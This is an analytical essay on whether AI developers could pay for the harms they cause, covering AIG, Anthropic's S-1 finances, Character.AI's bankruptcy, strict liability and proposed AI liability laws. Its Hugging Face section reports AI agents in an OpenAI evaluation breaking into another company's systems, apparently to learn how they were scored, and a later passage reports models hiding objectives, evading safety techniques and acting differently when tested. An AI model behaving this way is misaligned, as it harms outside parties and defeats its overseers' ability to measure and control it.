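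There is less evidence that AIG itself counted on a rescue. Its chief executive told the commission that he had heard from the "highest levels" that government help would not come. A New York Fed economist thought at the time that AIG was threatening asset sales to frighten officials into lending. The government took almost 80% of the company, so existing shareholders lost most of their ownership.

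### The public's gain on AIG and the cost of the crisis

Taxpayers made a cash profit on the rescue of AIG. The two companies that the New York Fed set up to hold AIG's mortgage assets made $9.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017) puts the Treasury's loss on its investment through the Troubled Asset Relief Program at $12.52 billion in cash, or $15 billion in a broader estimate by the Congressional Budget Office. Gains on other AIG shares and on the Fed's loans more than covered that loss. When the Treasury sold its last ordinary shares in December 2012, it reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion for itself and the Fed.

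The public's gain on the AIG rescue does not account for the harm from the financial crisis. According to the FCIC, by early 2011 more than 26 million Americans were unemployed, unable to find full-time work, or no longer looking for work; about four million families had lost their homes; and nearly $11 trillion of household wealth had vanished. If AIG's swaps caused more than about 0.2% of that loss in wealth, the public lost more than it gained on the rescue.

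AIG's share of the blame is hard to determine, and part of the wealth existed only because house prices were too high. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the commission, argued that the commission never found evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). He blamed government policies that promoted home ownership. The majority argued that AIG's protection made CDOs easier to sell, and that demand for CDOs funded more bad mortgages. Even on that view, AIG was one cause among many.

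### Money posted in advance

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires traders to put many standard swaps through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and pays if either side fails. The clearing house collects variation margin to cover losses that have already happened, and initial margin to cover losses that could happen while it closes out a failed trader's contracts. Initial margin resembles an assurance bond, except that the amount changes with the market.

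AIG had posted no initial margin and only part of the variation margin. Balson and Rausser (2016), in *Pretrade and risk-based clearing*, estimated that a system covering 99% of one-month price changes would have required a total of $7.68 billion in margin from AIG by February 2007, when its losses at market prices were still under $3 billion. AIG's trading partners did not demand substantial collateral until more than six months later, and then only $1.8 billion. An earlier demand would have forced the board to deal with the swaps while AIG could still afford to hedge them.

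Balson and Rausser had no market price index for CDOs from before 2006, so they extrapolated, and they did not model how AIG would have behaved. Their margin also depends on past price movements, and AIG sold most of the swaps by 2005, when prices were calm. If the price of a super-senior tranche typically moved by 0.1% of its face value over ten days (one standard deviation), covering 99% of such moves would have taken about 0.23% of face value. On $78 billion, that is $180 million, which was a small sum for AIG.

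Balson and Rausser reply that initial margin has to cover only the short period after a default, and that adding subjective judgments would make it unpredictable. This is reasonable for a clearing house, but it means that margin cannot correct a risk the whole market neglects. American rules for swaps outside clearing houses, phased in from 2016 to 2022, generally require enough margin to cover 99% of ten-day price moves, based on data that includes a period of financial stress. That helps with familiar dangers, but subprime CDOs had never been through a crash, so their own history included no such period.

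Margin also rises when prices become volatile, which is when cash is hardest to find. In late 2008, the 99% one-month margin figure for even an AAA mortgage index exceeded 30% of face value. A firm that posted little margin in calm years could therefore face a cash shortage like AIG's, though it would have accumulated fewer unpaid losses.

The swap rules would not have covered AIG's securities lending, and the money collected under them goes to trading partners, not to people who lose their jobs or homes. The rules also depend on a market price that can be checked daily. No such price exists for the harm an oil well or a nuclear plant might do, so a regulator who wants money in advance must estimate the amount another way.

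## How much harm AI developers could leave others to pay for

AI developers have not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Macondo or Fukushima, so the checklist's first step, writing down low, middle and high estimates of the harm, depends on comparisons with other disasters.

Trout uses $20 billion because that is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, offers two larger figures. He uses Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, as a benchmark for an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure. His benchmark for an engineered virus is the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The largest figure is 800 times the smallest, and none of the three is a forecast.

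Estimates of the probability vary just as widely, and they are opinions that aren't based on any accident record. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, while one in ten put it at 25% or more.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 in an S-1, the form a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion.

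Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender can exchange a $100 note for shares now worth $500, the company records a $400 loss, although no cash has left the company. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore arose because the company had become more valuable.

The notes do matter to accident victims in another way, because lenders share what is left of a bankrupt company with the victims, while shareholders are paid only after them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted into shares, which would put their holders behind the victims.

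Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half at positive $3.9 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, gives $112.4 billion in cash. Either cash total is more than five times Trout's $20 billion. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who could also sell their shares in it. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

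Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover the worst case. Nolan quotes the passage in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Trout's figures support the warning. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus to back every policy they sell, so a $16 trillion loss would be about 15 times that surplus.

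Victims of a bankrupt developer would also have to share what was left with its suppliers. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing. As a hypothetical example, suppose the company failed with $100 billion left for ordinary creditors. Victims claim $20 billion, and suppliers claim $200 billion for broken contracts, after subtracting what they could earn by renting the computers to someone else. Ordinary bankruptcy law ranks these claims equally, so the victims would receive about $9 billion, less than half of what the company owed them.

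### The $20 billion test with newer figures

Trout asked whether each type of developer could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. His figures are from mid-2025, and some are now far out of date.

| Developer | Trout's finding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Could pay, with net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Still have large businesses outside AI |
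| Anthropic | Probably insolvent, unless investors put in more money | Could pay from cash |
| OpenAI | Uncertain, depends on investors | Still depends on investors |
| xAI | Much less exposed than other startups | Part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June |
| Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably insolvent | No reason to revise the finding |

Anthropic's finances have changed the most. Trout valued the company at about $60 billion and put its yearly revenue at about $2 billion. The change took about 18 months, and a fall could be as fast, so a regulator cannot rely on a single assessment of a developer's ability to pay.

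OpenAI's ability to pay for harm is harder to assess. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. A $20 billion judgment would cost about as much as another year of such losses. Investors have been willing to cover these losses because they expect growth, but they might be less willing to pay for a disaster that had just put that growth in doubt.

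Trout counts the wealth of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, among the reasons that xAI could pay. But limited liability protects that fortune, so victims would get money from it only if Musk chose to contribute. Limited liability might also protect SpaceX's assets if a separate subsidiary runs the models.

Smaller startups have little that a court could sell. Their main assets are software, know-how and staff, and the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Some of these startups publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can download and run the models. Some leading developers of these open-weight models are Chinese, and a victim with an American judgment may struggle to collect from a company with no assets in America.

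### Whether any single firm could cover a catastrophe

Friedman argues that no AI firm is likely to be able to cover damages on the scale of Katrina or the pandemic. He and Trout seem to disagree mostly because they consider accidents of different sizes. The next table compares each developer's total market value with the harm. It assumes that a diversified firm is worth $3 trillion, consistent with Trout's statement that such firms are worth low trillions.

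| Developer | $20 billion harm | $125 billion harm | $16 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified firm worth $3 trillion | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Startup worth $1 billion | 5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

These are upper limits, since an accident would also reduce the firm's value. If Anthropic's value fell by 90%, as TEPCO's share price did, the company would still be worth $150 billion, and part of that drop would reflect the damages it was expected to pay. Friedman's claim is therefore right for a pandemic but too strong for a disaster like Katrina, at least for the richest developers.

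If safety spending worked as it does in the $20 billion example, a firm worth $1.5 trillion that could cause $16 trillion of harm would spend $132 million a year on safety, when the efficient amount would be $180 million. The $48 million shortfall would make the accident almost eleven times as likely, at 1 in 75,000 a year instead of 1 in 800,000.

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main distortion in this industry. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their firms had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. That fits the model if the firm can already pay for the accident, but inability to pay could still be the main distortion for larger accidents.

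He puts more weight on the race for market share. Competition encourages safety work that makes a product more reliable, because reliability helps to sell it, but research on rare disasters gives a firm little advantage over its rivals. Anthropic's filing gives some support for this, since the company warns that delaying a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

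Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which might offset these pressures. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects. That duty lets directors spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so accident victims cannot sue under it.

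### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people chat with AI versions of fictional and real characters. Several families sued it after their teenage children killed or harmed themselves (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it sells assets or reorganizes its debts.

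Character.AI named legal costs and possible liabilities among the causes of its bankruptcy, but it was also losing money on its operations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying the chief executive's court declaration, puts the losses at $8 million to $9 million a month. Monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025.

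Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and had an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December 2026, the company announced that another buyer had won the platform for over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

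Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. The buyer gets the chatbots and the users without the lawsuits. The families who are suing have to seek payment from the sale money instead, after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. Injury claims normally rank with ordinary unsecured debts, such as unpaid bills.

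If all the debts ranked equally and the sale money were the only asset, $32 million would pay 64 cents on the dollar on $50 million of debt. Adding $50 million of damages for the families would cut that to 32 cents for every creditor, before any costs. The court papers Bot Mutiny read do not explain how the company will treat the lawsuits.

The families may recover more from other defendants. They also sued Google, which in 2024 had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. Much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. A payment to owners shortly before large claims arrive is one of the checklist's warning signs, whatever the reason for it. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of the suits on undisclosed terms. Any liability insurance would be another source of compensation.

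Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so the auction price was about 3% of that. A young AI company's valuation is a poor guide to how much victims could collect from it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a second case, money is not the obstacle. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

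OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which implies that it did little harm but could easily have caused a disaster. It still had costs. The owner of a hacked system pays first for the investigation and repairs, and its customers may have to check their own systems. They bear those costs unless OpenAI pays voluntarily or someone has a legal claim against it, and by early December no court had decided whether anyone does.

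Hugging Face could consider at least two claims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of computer intrusions sue for their losses, but generally only if the intruder acted knowingly or intentionally. If no person at OpenAI told the agents to attack, a court would have to decide whether the agents' purpose counts as the company's. A negligence claim avoids that problem, but the industry has little settled practice for containing agents during tests, so a court would have little industry practice to judge OpenAI's care against.

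In negligence cases, American courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when the defendant did not injure the plaintiff or damage its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims for lost income from businesses near a huge gas leak for this reason. A serious cyberattack could interrupt thousands of businesses without damaging their property, so even a solvent developer might owe them nothing.

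California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). This is an argument about fault, so the state has to show what adequate safeguards would have been. A state can win penalties and court orders that change a company's conduct, but penalties normally go to the government, so Hugging Face may still have to bring its own claim even if California wins.

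### Which AI harms have a price

Copyright infringement is the AI harm with the clearest price, since the copied works can be counted. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Insurance did not cover the whole bill, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

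Faulty advice from AI also causes losses that a court can calculate, though the developer often doesn't pay them. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Courts have fined law firms that cited cases invented by AI. Insurance brokers cited by Trout expect existing policies to cover most accidents of this kind, although insurers have begun to add AI exclusions.

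| Harm | What people can measure | Who has paid or would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Number of works and a price for each | Developers, with some insurance |
| Faulty advice | Each customer's loss | Mostly the business that used the AI |
| Self-harm after chatbot use | Deaths and injuries, but their cause is in dispute | Families, unless they win or settle |
| Autonomous action | A few incidents, with no reliable frequency | Whoever the agent harms, unless a claim succeeds |
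| Help with weapons | Test results, but no record of disasters | Mostly the public |

Counting incidents does not fill the last two rows. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) cites an MIT database that classifies more than 1,700 AI risks and shows reported incidents rising. An insurer cannot turn those reports into a probability without knowing how often people used the systems. Many small incidents also do not show how likely a very large one is.

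Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, which gives them more evidence than BP had about its blowout preventer. A test can show that a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, but estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people would attempt it, how many would fail for other reasons, and how far the damage would spread.

The risk from AI models acting autonomously may be getting harder to measure. Anthropic reports in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, "may decline as a result". The models also write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a hidden fault could affect the work meant to find it.

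Trout thinks developers are doing too little to investigate rare disasters. He cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. A survey cannot show how much research would be efficient, but this result is consistent with the incentive he describes.

### Contracts, proof and rescue

Some AI contracts add to the developer's liability instead of moving it to customers. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities. A developer that promises to pay its customers' losses has more reason to prevent them. But thousands of customers use the same model, so a single flaw could lead them to file claims at the same time, much as AIG's trading partners all demanded collateral in the same week. Customers could then recover only as much as the developer was able to pay.

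It is harder to prove that a developer is responsible for harm when a person uses its model to commit a crime. The developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, or could have found the same information elsewhere. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may have a record of the conversation, but an open-weight developer usually doesn't, and someone else may have removed the model's safeguards after downloading it. Open-weight developers may therefore be the hardest to hold responsible, as well as the least able to pay.

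No special law caps AI developers' damages the way the Oil Pollution Act capped BP's, and past rescues offer less guidance than they do in banking. But a large developer's failure would hurt the companies that built data centres for it, and Anthropic's computing commitments alone are more than four times what the US government made available to AIG. Officials therefore have a reason to step in if a large developer is failing, and investors have a reason to expect that they would.

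### Where the comparison with oil, nuclear power and finance fails

An oil spill ends when someone plugs the well, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. A thief could also copy a closed model. Harm from copied models might therefore continue after the developer has gone bankrupt, in places where it never did business.

Oil regulators could draw on the records of thousands of similar wells, but AI developers release new models every few months, and a safe record for one model is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe. Unlike engineers of reactors and wells, AI developers can run the same model through thousands of simulated emergencies at low cost. These tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

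Victims of an AI accident may face a user, a company that built a product on the model, and the developer, each blaming the others, whereas Fukushima's victims had a single company to claim against. Unlike AIG's trading partners, strangers harmed by an AI system will have had no contract that let them demand cash in advance.

The possible gains from AI are larger too. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion faced a 1% yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster. The expected yearly loss would be $160 billion in total, of which its owners would bear $15 billion. If the activity earned $50 billion a year before accident costs, the owners would gain from continuing even though the expected harm was more than three times those earnings. Few deepwater wells or nuclear plants earn enough for their owners to knowingly accept a risk of that size.

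## Strict liability: making developers pay without proof of fault

Someone harmed by an AI system in the United States will usually have to prove that the developer was careless. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Legislators could impose it instead, and several texts from 2026 show how.

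### Why an unmeasured hazard favours strict liability

Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable, and when the hazard is poorly characterized it has little evidence except what other firms do. Suppose that in the $20 billion example every firm spends $10 million a year on safety, and courts accept this as reasonable care. A firm rich enough to pay for the harm then spends $10 million and owes nothing if an accident happens. The chance of an accident is about 0.61% a year, and victims bear an expected loss of $121 million a year. A strictly liable firm with the same assets spends $46.1 million, which lowers the chance to 0.1%.

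Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to study the danger. The study of the starting chance of an accident is worth $11.1 million a year to a firm that pays for all the harm, but nothing to a firm that only has to match the industry's $10 million, because that firm owes nothing regardless of what the study finds.

Courts in negligence cases also tend to ignore the decision to carry on the activity. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects the same in AI cases. If a developer runs all the usual tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then gets around its safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

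American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts to put the most advanced AI in that category.

Strict liability replaces the court's estimate of the hazard with the firm's, which helps only if the firm's estimate is better. BP and TEPCO were strictly liable for most of the harm to outsiders, and both underestimated the danger.

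The best evidence that strict liability changes behaviour is Alberini and Austin's comparison of American states, in which toxic releases became rarer and less severe under the rule. The comparison could understate the rule's effect if states with worsening spill problems are more likely to pass a strict law, or overstate it if states that pass such a law also tighten their inspections. Spills are also common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes, so the result shows that firms respond to the rule but not how strongly AI developers would.

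### Whether strict liability slows innovation

AI policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation is in place, and worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits. AI may benefit people who never pay the developer, but he thinks grants, tax credits and prizes are a better way to reward developers for this than letting them endanger others.

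His reply depends on the subsidies being large enough. Suppose the activity in the $20 billion example earns the firm $50 million a year before safety and accident costs, and gives outsiders another $30 million in benefits. With efficient care, safety spending and expected harm total $66.1 million a year. Society gains $13.9 million a year from the activity, but a strictly liable firm loses $16.1 million and shuts down. Under negligence, if the court knew the right standard, the firm would pay only $46.1 million for safety, make a profit of $3.9 million and continue.

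In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove most American makers out of that market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares current advocates of AI liability to earlier generations of tort reformers, who also believed they were doing good. The essay concedes that today's advocates have a point, since users with little technical knowledge may otherwise bear the risk.

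### Four texts from 2024 to 2026

The most complete American text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published it in July 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the aim as making it easier for third parties to sue.

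The week before, Republican senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. His call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Democrat Chris Murphy then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable.

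The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies from December 9, 2026, to products newly placed on the market.

| | ARCH Act | CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Model state bill | House discussion draft | Senate proposal | Law from December 9, 2026 |
| Who pays | Frontier AI developers | AI developers | Developers and operators of AI agents | Manufacturers, including software developers, and some importers and sellers |
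| What a victim must show about the developer | Nothing about its care | Nothing about its care | It lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack | Its product was defective |
| Harm covered | Catastrophes only | Harm caused by AI agents | Hacking | Death, injury, and damage to personal property or data |
| A break-in like the one at Hugging Face | Almost certainly too small | Probably covered | Covered if the safeguards were unreasonable | Not covered, since the victim is a company |

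The Senate proposal is thus a negligence rule, although its sponsors present it as a way to make technology companies answer for their agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. The proposal would remove the hacking law's intent requirement, one of the obstacles Hugging Face faces, but a court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

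### Choosing between developer, deployer and user

The ARCH Act makes only frontier AI developers liable and exempts the businesses that deploy their models, the cloud companies that host them and the people who use them. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model.

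Under the ARCH Act, if a hospital recklessly lets a model control drug pumps without supervision and a hundred patients die, the developer pays for the hospital's recklessness. The victims could sue the hospital only under other laws, which the Act leaves in place. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

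An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, addresses judgment-proof developers through its rules for deployers. According to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim would still have someone to sue, and deployers would have a reason to check a developer's finances before buying.

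Developers sometimes argue that users should check a model's output. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a German court rejected that argument and held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Another Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would instead give developers conditional immunity when a professional uses their AI to serve clients.

The ARCH Act's definition of a developer also includes any company that controls the developer through day-to-day authority over how it trains, tests or releases models. A parent could not avoid liability by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with few assets and continuing to run it. It might avoid liability by leaving the subsidiary's managers alone, since the Act exempts passive investors. Akey and Appel studied a similar gap after the *Bestfoods* ruling.

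A company must also have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations to count as a frontier developer. The bill puts this figure in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. As training becomes more efficient, a company could build a dangerous model without crossing the threshold. A legislature could avoid this problem by relying only on the bill's other condition, that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, but companies would then find it harder to know in advance whether the law covered them.

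### Open-weight models

The ARCH Act makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release. After that the developer owes nothing under the Act, even though the copies may still be in use.

Critics can fairly object that strict liability would stop many releases of open-weight models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. The developer would bear the risk of releasing one and collect only a small part of the benefit, so the subsidy argument is stronger here than for a model sold by subscription. But the harm from a stolen or misused copy is also harder to stop, which is a reason to make the developer consider it before release.

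The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project is clearly exempt, but a large company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its other products is a harder case. A manufacturer that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software.

The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That would make it easier to sue a foreign open-weight developer, but not to collect damages from one.

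Some harm is too indirect for any of these texts to cover. If one company's release helps rivals catch up, and another company then rushes out an unsafe model, Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the first company liable.

### Which harms count

The ARCH Act covers four kinds of catastrophe: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths, injuries and damage from separate events within twelve months count together, so a developer can be liable even if no single event reaches a threshold.

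The thresholds keep ordinary lawsuits out of the Act, but they work poorly for companies with limited assets. A company worth less than $1 billion becomes strictly liable for property damage only when the damage exceeds everything it owns. Accidents it could pay for remain under ordinary negligence and product liability law. In the $20 billion example, a $1 billion firm spends nothing on safety under strict liability, and the ARCH Act would not change that because it does not require the firm to hold more money.

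Anthropic's proposed October 2026 bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion of damage, according to Kyrylenko (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*.

In contrast, the EU directive covers even a single injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. But only individuals can claim, and property used exclusively for work is excluded. If an AI agent shut down thousands of businesses for a week, they could not recover their losses under the directive and would have to rely on national law.

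### Proving that the model caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim must still prove causation. Under the ARCH Act, a victim must show that a frontier model caused the catastrophe, and the Act has no special rule for obtaining the developer's records of how people used the model.

The Act helps victims more when several developers worked on a model, because victims can claim the full amount from any developer in its "chain of development". The chain includes whoever trained the original model, modified it or published the weights. It also covers distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer might therefore have to defend itself because a competitor copied its model without permission, although the Act excludes contributions too remote to be a proximate cause, meaning one the law treats as close enough to the harm to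 count.

Under the EU directive, victims must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the victim has shown that whichever it presumes is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions.

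Requiring proof of a defect can bring back some of the difficulties of negligence. If every available model gives criminals the same help, the developer can argue that users were not entitled to expect anything safer. In a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) also takes the product approach, classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute describes proof of a defect as a significant hurdle, and the ARCH Act does not require it.

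Courts can sometimes infer fault without technical evidence, as in Lior's example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Such inferences work when everyone knows how a safe product behaves, but nobody has a comparable rule for an AI agent doing a week of unsupervised research.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, urged the EU to go further and make providers of general-purpose AI strictly liable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement, so national laws govern claims that fall outside the product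 directive.

### Dangers that nobody knew about

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on sale was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and it is the clause that matters most for a poorly characterized hazard.

The test is objective, so a manufacturer cannot plead ignorance of a danger that researchers elsewhere already understood. It also covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can lose the defence when researchers learn how to find the flaw, even years after release. A company that publishes weights arguably gives up control on release, so later discoveries may not count against it.

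Supporters of the defence argue that nobody can take precautions against an undiscoverable danger, and that making the firm pay anyway would turn it into an insurer for its customers and might keep useful products off the market. But the firm can still choose how much research to do and how quickly to release the product. The defence fails if an existing test would have found the flaw, so a firm that never develops a better test keeps the defence. This weakness is serious for AI because developers do much of the research that produces the tests.

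If a firm with ample assets in the $20 billion example expects the defence to succeed half the time, its expected payment after an accident falls to $10 billion. It then spends $32.2 million a year on safety instead of $46.1 million, and the chance of an accident doubles to 0.2%.

EU member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify it in the public interest. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that keeps control of its model has no such defence, even if the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". For open-weight models, though, the Act covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, so courts would again have to decide what the developer could have known. A legislature that wants open-weight developers to investigate their models before release should delete those two words, or define harm as foreseeable whenever reasonable testing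 would have revealed it.

### Caps and contracts

Neither the ARCH Act nor the EU directive caps damages. The EU's previous directive, from 1985, let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at no less than €70 million, but the new one drops that option. The ARCH Act does cap the civil penalties that a state attorney general can seek at $5 million per violation, except after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

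A legislature can remove the liability cap without spending money, and doing so exposes solvent firms to larger losses, but it has no effect on a firm whose assets are worth less than the cap.

The ARCH Act also cancels contracts that would require anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act, so developers cannot use such contracts to shift these costs to customers. Read literally, the clause also covers liability insurance, because an insurance policy is a contract in which the insurer promises to indemnify the developer. A state that adopted the bill and then required developers to buy insurance would need to add an exception.

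### What the administration and the developers want

The Trump administration also says it wants developers to be liable, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. On October 9 the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not specify a penalty.

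Bessent's phrase sounds like strict liability, but existing law mostly requires fault. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and finds few precedents for dividing responsibility between developers and users. Weil gave Bloomberg the example of an agent doing something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls on legislators to change this.

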